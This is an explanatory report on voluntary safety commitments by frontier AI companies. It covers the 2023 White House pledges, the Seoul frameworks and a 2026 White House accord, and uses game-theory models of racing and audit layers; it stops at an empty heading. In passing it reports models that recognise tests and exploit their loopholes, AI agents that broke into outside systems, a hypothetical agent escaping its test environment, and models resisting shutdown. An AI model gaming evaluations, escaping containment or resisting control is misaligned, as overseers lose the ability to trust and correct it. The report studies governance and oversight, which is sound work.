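# Voluntary AI company governance and government engagement as safety measures: what they guarantee and how well they work

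## What AI companies have promised, and what would count as keeping it

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Since 2023, these companies and others have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, publish what they find, protect the models from theft and, more recently, give access to auditors and government testers. No law required most of these safety promises when the companies made them, so they are called voluntary commitments.

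The most demanding promises deal with severe risks. A model might help someone with little training make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. It might let attackers break into computer systems faster than defenders can repair them. Or a highly autonomous model might act against the wishes of the people responsible for it and resist their attempts to stop it, which researchers call loss of control.

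Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices real help with weapons, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In their own security analyses, companies also describe criminals and state-linked groups using AI in cyberattacks. Much less is known about how a loss of control over AI might begin, as the World Internet Conference acknowledges in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026).

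### The promises in order

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple in July 2024, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies undertook to:

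1. test their models through red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to make a model do harm, with attention to misuse, societal risks and national security;
2. work toward sharing information with other companies and governments about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards;
3. invest in cybersecurity and in protection against insiders, so as to guard unreleased model weights;
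4. give outsiders incentives, such as bounties, to find and report weaknesses;
5. develop watermarks or similar tools that let people recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, and on appropriate and inappropriate uses;
7. prioritise research on societal risks, including bias, discrimination and threats to privacy;
8. develop and deploy frontier AI to help with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer.

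The companies intended these commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Commitments about particular models at first applied only to models more powerful than any then released, so a company slightly behind the leaders could release its next model without being bound by them. The September version instead applied them to models more powerful than the company's own best model. None of the eight commitments, in either version, required a company to withhold a model that did badly in its tests.

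In the UK and South Korean governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies promised in May 2024 to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025. They also reaffirmed the practices on the White House list, in nearly the same words. Besides the large American developers, the signatories included Zhipu from China, Mistral from France, and Naver and Samsung from South Korea.

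The Seoul signatories agreed on what such a framework would contain. A company would assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before release. It would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how it chose them. It would describe the safeguards that keep the risk below those thresholds, and what it would do if a model reached them anyway. If no safeguards could keep the risk below the thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

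The signatories also promised to keep improving their methods, assign roles and resources for the work, report publicly on how they were carrying it out, and explain what part outsiders play, if any, in checking them. But a company may withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, though it should still share the details with trusted bodies such as its home government. It may also change its approach as the science develops, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

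Some companies had a framework before Seoul. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had a frontier safety framework by December 2025 and four more had joined the Seoul commitments. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without a framework, including Mistral and Zhipu. Companies also revise these documents often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's.

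The US government returned to voluntary arrangements in 2026. The 2 June executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directed agencies to design a scheme in which developers could give the government up to 30 days' early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. It ruled out any licensing requirement. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026), but it created no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

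### How a framework works

A frontier safety framework is essentially a set of if-then rules. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain protections in place before continuing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes these rules with two terms from risk management. A key risk indicator is a measurable stand-in for how dangerous the model is, and a key control indicator is a measurable stand-in for how well the safeguards work. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own threshold. If it cannot, the company should pause.

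Suppose a company has just trained a model called K. The company's framework has a capability threshold for biological weapons, worded much like one of Anthropic's. A model meets the threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

The company first tests K. Biologists write difficult questions and compare K's answers with those of experts. Then the company runs an uplift trial, in which one group of novices attempts a harmless stand-in task with K's help and another group attempts it with only a search engine. To find out the most K can do, the testers use a version that has not been trained to refuse, and they give it tools and time. Suppose the novices with K get five of eight steps right and the others get three.

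A low score would have been less reassuring than it once was. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability can go undetected before release.

Next the company compares the result with the threshold. The threshold contains no number, so the company must judge whether five steps against three amounts to "significant" help. A cautious company will act as if K had crossed the threshold unless it can rule that out. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all did this with new models in 2025, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*.

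So the company applies safeguards. It trains K to refuse dangerous requests, filters what users send and what K sends back, and watches for suspicious patterns of use. It also tightens the protection of K's weights, the numbers K learned in training, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the filters. Then the company pays skilled testers to attack the safeguards. If they get through in an afternoon, the safeguards exist but provide little protection.

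The company decides whether to release K only after this testing. If the testers fail after weeks of trying, the company may judge the remaining risk acceptable and release K, either to everyone or only to vetted customers. If they succeed, its pause commitment applies and it must hold K back until it has better safeguards. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, only nine contained conditions for halting a release, and only eight for halting development.

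Halting development matters separately because K could do harm before any customer sees it, for instance if someone steals the weights. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses this with two capability levels. Once a model reaches "High", OpenAI must have robust safeguards before release and suitable security during development. Once a model reaches "Critical", for example by enabling an expert to create a highly dangerous new biological threat, OpenAI must have safeguards during development even if it never plans to release the model.

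The company also has to revisit K after the launch. Attackers find new methods, and new software built around a model can make it more capable, so Stelling and colleagues want companies to keep checking their safeguards even when the model stays the same.

### Four questions about a promise

Whether a company has kept a promise of this kind depends on four separate questions:

- **Was the promise specific?** Two people who read it should be able to agree on what would break it.
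- **Did the company carry it out?**
- **Did that reduce harm**, compared with what would have happened without the promise?
- **Can an outsider tell**, from evidence that the company does not control?

The third White House commitment, to protect model weights, is fairly definite in some parts and vague in others. It commits companies to limiting access to people whose jobs require it and to running a programme to detect insider threats. It also commits them to keeping the weights in an "appropriately secure environment", but does not specify whether that means secure against a lone criminal or against a foreign intelligence service.

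A company could write a more specific version for itself, promising that no more than 40 named employees can access the weights and that two of them must approve every copy. It would break that promise if, a month before a launch, managers gave 200 engineers access to speed up the work.

A second company follows the same rule exactly, but an intruder takes over the accounts of two of the 40 employees and copies the file. The company kept its promise, and the weights were stolen anyway. Even if there had been no theft, that wouldn't show that the promise prevented one. Perhaps nobody tried to steal the weights, or the company might have guarded them just as closely without the promise, because they are among the most valuable things a frontier developer owns.

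A third company guards its weights well but publishes nothing about how, because details could help attackers. Outsiders can't tell it apart from a company that did nothing. Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they searched companies' public documents up to the end of 2024. They found no adequate evidence on any part of the weights commitment for 11 of the 16 signatories. This doesn't prove that the 11 broke their word. The companies had promised public reporting only in the sixth commitment, they may have had security reasons for silence, and some of them develop few models of their own. But the White House had set up no mechanism for monitoring the commitments, so public documents were the only evidence available.

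Outsiders sometimes cannot read the wording of a commitment. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government did not publish the voluntary framework that followed the June 2026 order.

### What different evidence can show

The text of a promise is good evidence of whether it was specific, but of little else, because a company may do more or less than it wrote. Earlier versions help somewhat, because readers can see whether the company weakened the promise as its models approached the point where it would constrain the company. But a company may also change its rules because it has learned something, and Stelling and colleagues found that outsiders cannot easily tell which reason applies when the company publishes no list of changes with reasons.

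Public scorecards compare companies' disclosures with their commitments. Because they score what companies disclose, a company that documents mediocre work can outscore one that does good work without publishing it. Internal documents and staff testimony show more directly what a company did, but they reach the public in fragments, often through people in dispute with the company.

Government testers can examine a model without relying on the developer's reported results, which is an advantage over any scorecard. But a test covers one version of a model for a limited time, and confidentiality rules, which the June 2026 order provides for, may keep the findings from the public.

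Incidents are the most direct evidence on the question about harm. An incident can prove that a safeguard failed, but not how often it had worked before. A lack of reported incidents proves much less, especially where companies have no routine way to report them. The World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

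Theory can show when a company would gain by breaking its word, but not whether any company has done so. Other industries have decades of experience with self-regulation, and in some cases its results have been measured. The comparison is imperfect because aviation and nuclear power improved their safety practices gradually by learning from accidents, while some of the harms that frontier developers promise to prevent could be irreversible.

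Law lets a regulator demand evidence that a company would not otherwise publish, but it does not make a vague promise clearer. California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation.

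## Why a company would keep or break a voluntary promise

Suppose a company has promised to hold back a model until its safeguards pass a test, and they fail it just before the launch. Fixing them will take two months. If the company cares only about money, it keeps the promise when

cost of keeping it < chance that a breach becomes known × loss that follows.

Say the delay would cost $200 million in sales. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If the company launches anyway, there is a 20% chance that outsiders find out, and then it would lose $500 million as customers and staff leave. The expected loss is $100 million, so the company breaks its promise. Better verification or a larger penalty would reverse that choice:

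| Situation | Cost of keeping the promise | Chance a breach becomes known | Loss if it does | Expected loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $200m | 20% | $500m | $100m | Break |
| Better verification | $200m | 50% | $500m | $250m | Keep |
| Larger penalty | $200m | 20% | $1,200m | $240m | Keep |
| Better verification, but a rival is about to launch | $400m | 50% | $500m | $250m | Break |

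The chance that a breach becomes known depends partly on how the promise is worded. Outsiders must learn what the company did and then agree that it broke the promise. If they have a 40% chance of learning the facts and, because the promise is vague, a 50% chance of then agreeing, the combined chance is 20%. Small fines make little difference. California can fine a company at most $1 million per violation, which would add $200,000 to the expected loss at that 20% chance.

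A company may also be careful because its leaders care about the harm, or because a safer model may sell better or prevent an expensive accident. But a company doesn't receive all the benefits of its safety work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies a language model to competing firms, which build products on it. The developer may spend less on safety than would be best for the industry, because nobody pays it for the full value of that work.

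### Two rivals

How much a company loses by keeping a promise depends on what its rivals do. Suppose companies A and B each choose to be cautious or to race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, in arbitrary units.

| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B is cautious, A gets 8 by racing and 6 by being cautious. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and 1 by being cautious. So A races either way, and so does B, and they get 3 each when they could have had 6 each by both being cautious. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be cautious doesn't help by itself, because it doesn't change these payoffs.

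More than 1,200 staff at the leading developers signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They said that competitive pressure prevents any one company from slowing down alone.

The incentives change if racing is dangerous enough to the company doing it. Suppose the risk of a disaster cuts the payoff from racing against a cautious rival from 8 to 5. Now A prefers caution if B is cautious, but still prefers to race if B races. Neither company is tempted to cheat if it expects the other to be cautious, but each still needs to be confident that the other will be. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find the same two cases in a more general model. When the risk is low relative to the profit from further development, a firm continues whatever its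 rival does. When the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops too. They cite remarks from January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both favoured a pause that every competitor joined. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

Conditional promises can help even in the original game, provided that the companies choose repeatedly and can see what the other did. Suppose they choose every quarter, with no known final quarter. Each promises to stay cautious as long as the other does, and to race permanently once it sees the other racing. A company that cheats gains 2 per quarter until its rival notices, then loses 3 per quarter from then on. If each company values a quarter's payoff at 70% of the previous quarter's, cheating doesn't pay when the rival notices after one or two quarters, but it does pay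 when the rival takes three. (Caution holds as long as 0.7ᵏ is at least 0.4, where k is the number of quarters before the rival notices.)

A competitor clause makes a company's promise conditional by letting it lower its safeguards if a rival proceeds without comparable ones. The clause supports mutual caution only if the companies can see each other's safeguards. If they can't, a company may lower its own on mere suspicion or fail to notice a real breach. Anthropic similarly said that a pause would need the other leading developers to join and a credible way to show they had slowed (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

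Some experimental evidence suggests that how safely people act in a race depends on their opponent. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a repeated race in pairs. In each round, a player could take one safe step or one and a half unsafe ones. Unsafe steps earned more immediately but raised the player's chance of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers predicted less unsafe play at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. However, players were more likely to choose unsafe steps after their opponent had, and tended to choose them more when they were behind. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, and the players weren't running companies, so this is suggestive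 at best.

### Formal models of AI races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early model of a race between AI teams. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, so e measures how much it minds losing.

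Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now has a higher chance of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if that number exceeds 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. With two teams that mind losing only half as much, it is zero.

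In this model, disaster is more likely when the teams know each other's capability. In the two-team example, the chance rises from 50% to 67%, because the leader cuts back on safety whenever its rival is close behind. The teams learn only how capable their rivals are, and each sets its safety level once, so they can't respond to a broken promise. The result is therefore not an argument against transparency about whether companies keep their promises.

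Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model promises directly in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. In each round of the model, a developer either takes precautions, which cost money and time, or skips them and moves faster. Suppose skipping them makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. If skipping them also carries more than about a 78% risk of losing everything, developers take precautions without any promise. If the risk is below about 33%, developers as a group do better by skipping them. Between those values, developers skip precautions even though they would all do better by taking them.

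Developers can also sign a promise to each other to act safely. If one signs and cheats, the other signatory or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. Developers who refuse to sign can take risks without punishment. Han and colleagues found that this arrangement produced much more safety than punishment alone when the danger was in the middle range, without suppressing useful risk-taking when the danger was low. However, in the model, the only loss from a disaster is the risk-taker's own winnings. If a disaster also hurt the public, skipping precautions could do more harm than good even when the chance of disaster was well below 33%.

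Whether a company keeps its promise also depends on someone punishing companies that break theirs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that AI companies need a way to police one another, and that their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, falls far short of its counterpart in nuclear power.

Two models from 2026 differ on how much one company can achieve alone. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety, and the more firms there are, the larger the share each spends on speed. Above a certain number, the firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a disaster caused by a rival would hit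 them anyway. But if one firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its rivals slow down too, the researchers told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a weaker response. Gan models three developers racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. A common rule chosen to maximise the developers' joint payoff would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. If only one developer adopts that slower pace, the other two cut the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction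 achieved by the common rule.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord. Because the Accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, each developer gains as much as before from going faster. The Accord's audits could still reduce risk by making developers work harder on safety. In the model, if every developer raised the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, even though developers would also go faster.

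In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to go slower would not hold, because each developer would gain by speeding up again. The developers choose one research share for the whole period, so none of them can threaten to retaliate. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a model that lets firms retaliate. Two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When this risk is low, the firms race. When it is intermediate, either racing or mutual restraint can last, and the firms can maintain restraint by threatening to race forever after any breach. When it is high, restraint can still last, but a plan to race whatever happens can't, because the leader would do better by slowing down for a while.

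Secrecy weakens the threat of retaliation. If firms can see each other's models only after release, one can build a lead before the other reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms then hold back only if the delay between development and release is short enough. The firms also consider only their own lost profits, so a risk too low to make them hold back could still be unacceptable to the public.

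Monitoring may also have to improve over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a pause between two countries whose supply of AI chips keeps growing. A country that cheats late in the pause can catch up faster than one that cheats early, leaving the other less time to respond. In Gan's example, the agreement can hold for about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. The same reasoning seems to apply to companies that pause training while continuing to build data centres.

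### Why a promise that costs nothing says little

Outsiders also use promises to judge whether a company is serious about safety. Suppose half of all companies are serious, and promising to be careful places no burden on them. Serious and unserious companies will both promise, because it pleases customers and governments, so outsiders have no reason to change their estimate of 50%. Now suppose the promise includes opening training records to inspectors, which all of the serious companies but only a quarter of the unserious ones are willing to do. Out of eight companies, four serious ones and one unserious one will make this promise, so a company that makes it has an 80% chance of being serious.

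*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the word "fakeability" for how easily a company can send a signal without doing what it implies. Costly signals are harder to fake. Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre on security and technology, distinguishes four kinds:

- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment before an audience that will penalise the company for backing down.
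- **Sunk costs** are paid at the start, for example by building large testing facilities.
- **Instalment costs** fall due in the future, as with continuing verification of AI systems.
- **Reducible costs** are paid at the start but can be recovered later, as with investments in models whose workings people can interpret more easily.

Most voluntary commitments are attempts by a company to make breaking its promise harmful to itself. This works only if the audience can detect a breach and cares about it. Spending on a testing facility is easier to see than a breach, but once the company has spent the money, the spending gives it no further financial reason to act on bad test results. Continuing inspection is more useful because it takes company resources and raises the chance that a breach becomes known.

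In summer 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and Anthropic paused some for several weeks after their AI agents broke into outside systems (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). A frontier developer loses time against its rivals when it stops training, so these pauses are better evidence of seriousness than a statement in favour of pausing. They are still weak evidence of how the companies will act in future, since both had an urgent problem to fix. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

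### The arguments for and against voluntary governance

Supporters say voluntary commitments are faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules, as several people told Transformer for its article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Companies also know their models better than a regulator does, and can revise their rules as testing methods improve. The race models can't really test this argument, because in them everyone already knows what the safe choice is. In practice, developers are still working that out, and a law passed too early might require the wrong tests.

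*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that private bodies compete to develop standards and audits, while a government licenses and reviews those bodies. This would still allow experimentation without leaving companies to judge themselves.

Supporters also object to comparing real companies with an ideal government. *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) makes this point and argues that self-regulation can work when users can see the improvements. The keep-or-break condition supports this argument only for some promises. Users quickly notice if a chatbot becomes abusive, but they can't see whether the company ran its biological weapons tests properly or keeps its model weights secure, so market pressure is weakest for promises about severe risks.

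The flexibility that supporters value also makes promises easier to escape. Unlike a signatory in the model by Han and colleagues, a real company can amend its policy before doing what the old version prohibited. It may lose some trust, but probably less than by breaking a rule still in force.

Critics object that nobody enforces voluntary promises. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways of governing how companies run their models and rates industry self-regulation the weakest, partly because three of the mechanisms it examines need a trusted outside verifier. That rating assumes self-regulation without independent certification, so it doesn't show how well a voluntary scheme with outside auditors would work. Breaking a voluntary promise can still have consequences for a company, because customers, staff and governments can all react, but only if they find out.

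Companies also choose the terms of their promises, and a promise is easiest to keep when it requires nothing new. The White House commitments included incentives for reporting weaknesses, and OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta all had programmes that paid outsiders for finding security bugs. A year after the first commitments, Transformer reported that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models, and that the other three excluded ways of getting a model to help with misuse. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, said that even programmes like these arguably complied. A company will keep a promise this loose even if nobody is watching, because it requires so little, but keeping it may not make anyone safer.

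The most serious objection is that voluntary promises delay laws that would do more. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes Wagner's warning about "ethics washing", in which companies use talk of ethics to avoid regulation. If legislators wait because of a promise, the company benefits immediately, whether or not it keeps its word. The threat of a law can give the company a reason to keep the promise, but only while legislators are ready to act if it doesn't.

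Companies don't always want to avoid regulation, though. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm may want rules for the whole industry because they would stop its rivals from racing ahead while it is careful. Calling for regulation in general terms commits a company to little, so it doesn't show whether the company wants rules or hopes to avoid them. Supporting a particular bill that would let inspectors into its own offices is better evidence that it wants them.

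## What the published commitments say, clause by clause

A promise guarantees nothing if a company can keep it whatever it does. The most recent promises are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on Truth Social on 29 September 2026, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Its six signatories don't include Amazon or Microsoft, which both signed the 2023 White House commitments. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI in general, so the title doesn't limit the Accord to machines far more capable than people.

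### The four layers of the Accord

The Accord combines four layers of checks, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). With the details that other news reports give, they are:

1. internal controls, with which the company monitors "the capabilities and alignment" of its models (alignment here means how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers intended);
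2. an internal team that oversees the models and has enough authority to act;
3. an external auditor, who assesses whether the systems work as their designers intended;
4. an independent committee of the company's board, which reviews progress reports on the controls.

Suppose an AI agent at one of these companies tries to escape its test environment. The controls record the attempt, and the internal team reads the record and stops the test. Months later, the auditor compares the record with the team's response, and the board committee reads a report on both. Each layer can catch what the others missed if it gathers its own evidence. If each layer independently misses 30% of serious problems (an invented number), less than 1% will get past all four. But if the team, the auditor and the committee all rely on the controls' records, none of them will catch a problem that was never recorded,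 and the four layers together will still miss at least 30%.

So a lot depends on how much the auditor can see. Trump told reporters that it is "very hard" for an outsider to get into these models because they are so complex (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). If he is right, auditors will rely heavily on company staff to show them where to look.

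The auditor's question is also narrow. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes it as whether AI systems are working as their designers intended. This covers an agent that breaks into another company's network against its developer's wishes. But if a developer designs a model to answer any question about virology, and the model then helps someone make a pathogen, an auditor could truthfully report that it works as intended.

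According to The Straits Times, the companies also agreed to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This is a promise to make an effort, so another break-in like those by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026 would not in itself break it. To show a breach, an outsider would need to prove that the company had hardly tried, and the evidence for that is inside the company. A promise that agents will have no internet access during certain tests would be much easier to check, since a single connection would break it.

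Nobody announced a way to enforce the Accord. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims by businesses and would be a natural place to complain about a company that publicly promised an audit and didn't carry one out.

### The December deadlines

The Accord had no dates until 3 December 2026, when the White House published five deadlines. The companies had agreed on them with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) is the source for the commitments in the first two columns below. The third column covers how an outsider could establish a breach.

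| Deadline | Commitment | Could an outsider show a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | With difficulty, because a company can give an existing team this title |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Only if the company has to name the auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes, because an announcement is public |
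| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Only if the company publishes the standards |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent committee of the board to meet and check compliance | Hardly, because a company that holds no meeting may still have aimed to |

The dates make the Accord more definite than it was in September. From 1 January anyone can ask each company who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract on 31 December 2026, receive its first report in 2028 and still have kept this commitment.

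Each company also hires its own auditor. This is normal in financial auditing, but there the law sets out what an auditor must check and who receives the report. None of the five commitments requires anyone to publish the findings or send them to the government. An auditor might find that a company ignored its own safety team, tell the company, and have no further role. The company could find this useful, but customers, staff and lawmakers would have no new reason to react.

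The deadlines come in a slightly odd order, because the companies will hire auditors a month before they need any minimum standards for the auditors to apply. They also aim to hold the board committee's compliance review by the day the standards are due, so the committee may have very little to examine in its first review. The standards are internal, so the six companies could adopt different minimums.

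### Supporters and critics of the Accord

Supporters mostly defend the Accord as a beginning. After the White House meeting, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the Accord "a start" and said it wasn't the only thing the companies would do. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said the developers were "moving together as one" and saw no conflict between innovation and safety. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

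The practical case for the Accord is that the alternative in September 2026 was probably nothing. Duball describes it as a stopgap, with Trump opposed to federal legislation and Congress at an impasse. The Accord also leaves room for a later law, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). If Congress later requires audits, companies that already have auditors, standards and board committees could comply sooner.

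Critics think the signatories got a good deal. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Newsweek's commentary, summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), objected to the phrase "morally binding", arguing that morality is a strange thing to rely on in corporate boardrooms. This criticism seems too quick, since many people at these companies have moral concerns about AI. But a moral obligation doesn't specify how good a company's audit has to be.

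Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks, because the American public bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. On this view, the Accord could work as written and still leave the race in place.

The audits can still help, because some failures come from carelessness or poor information rather than a deliberate choice to race. An auditor might find that nobody was reading the logs of a test environment, and the company might fix this at once because it never wanted the problem. Audits will probably help most with mistakes like this, and least when a company knows about a risk and has decided to accept it.

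Many people wanted something stronger. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. The poll came before the Accord, so it doesn't measure people's reaction to it. Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but he named no members.

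### Scoring twelve frameworks

Frontier safety frameworks are much more detailed than the Accord. All six signatories have one, as do Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft and Naver. Stelling and colleagues, of the research organisation SaferAI, scored all twelve against 65 criteria, which they based on risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance.

One criterion, for example, is whether the company defines its risk tolerance, meaning the greatest risk it will accept. A company could express this as a number of deaths for biological risks, or as economic damage for cyberattacks. A clear description in words would also count. On each criterion, a framework could score 0% for no mention, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial treatment, then 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. Firm commitments such as "we will" scored higher than discretionary ones such as "we may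 consider". One researcher assigned each initial score, and two others reviewed it.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and Nvidia (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The median was 18%. The researchers disclose a conflict of interest in G42's score, because SaferAI had contributed to writing G42's framework.

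The overall score is the average of four dimensions, which count equally:

| Dimension | What it covers | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Which dangers the company looks for, and how it works out the ways they could lead to harm | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk it accepts, and which measurements trigger which safeguards | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
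| Risk treatment | The safeguards, and how it checks that they keep working | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who can challenge the decision, and who audits it | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The peer ceiling in the last column is the score of an imaginary company that copied the best clause any company uses for each criterion. Suppose there are only two criteria with equal weight. Company A scores 60% and 10% on them, while company B scores 20% and 50%. Both average 35%. A company that copied A on the first and B on the second would get 60% and 50%, so the peer ceiling is 55%. Stelling and colleagues did this with all 65 criteria and got 54%, three times the median.

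This result is evidence against the common excuse that stronger commitments are impractical or premature. Every point in the 54% comes from a commitment that at least one company has already put in writing. However, one company may not be able to carry out all of them at once, because each takes resources and no company has tried the full set. Even the imaginary company falls well short of the standard. It scores only 39% on risk analysis, which suggests that companies don't yet have good methods for deciding how much risk is too much.

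Risk governance has a much higher ceiling, but its median score is only 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas some of the methods for analysing AI risk have not been invented yet. If so, the low governance scores are harder to excuse, because a company can appoint someone to check its work without any new science.

### What is missing from the frameworks

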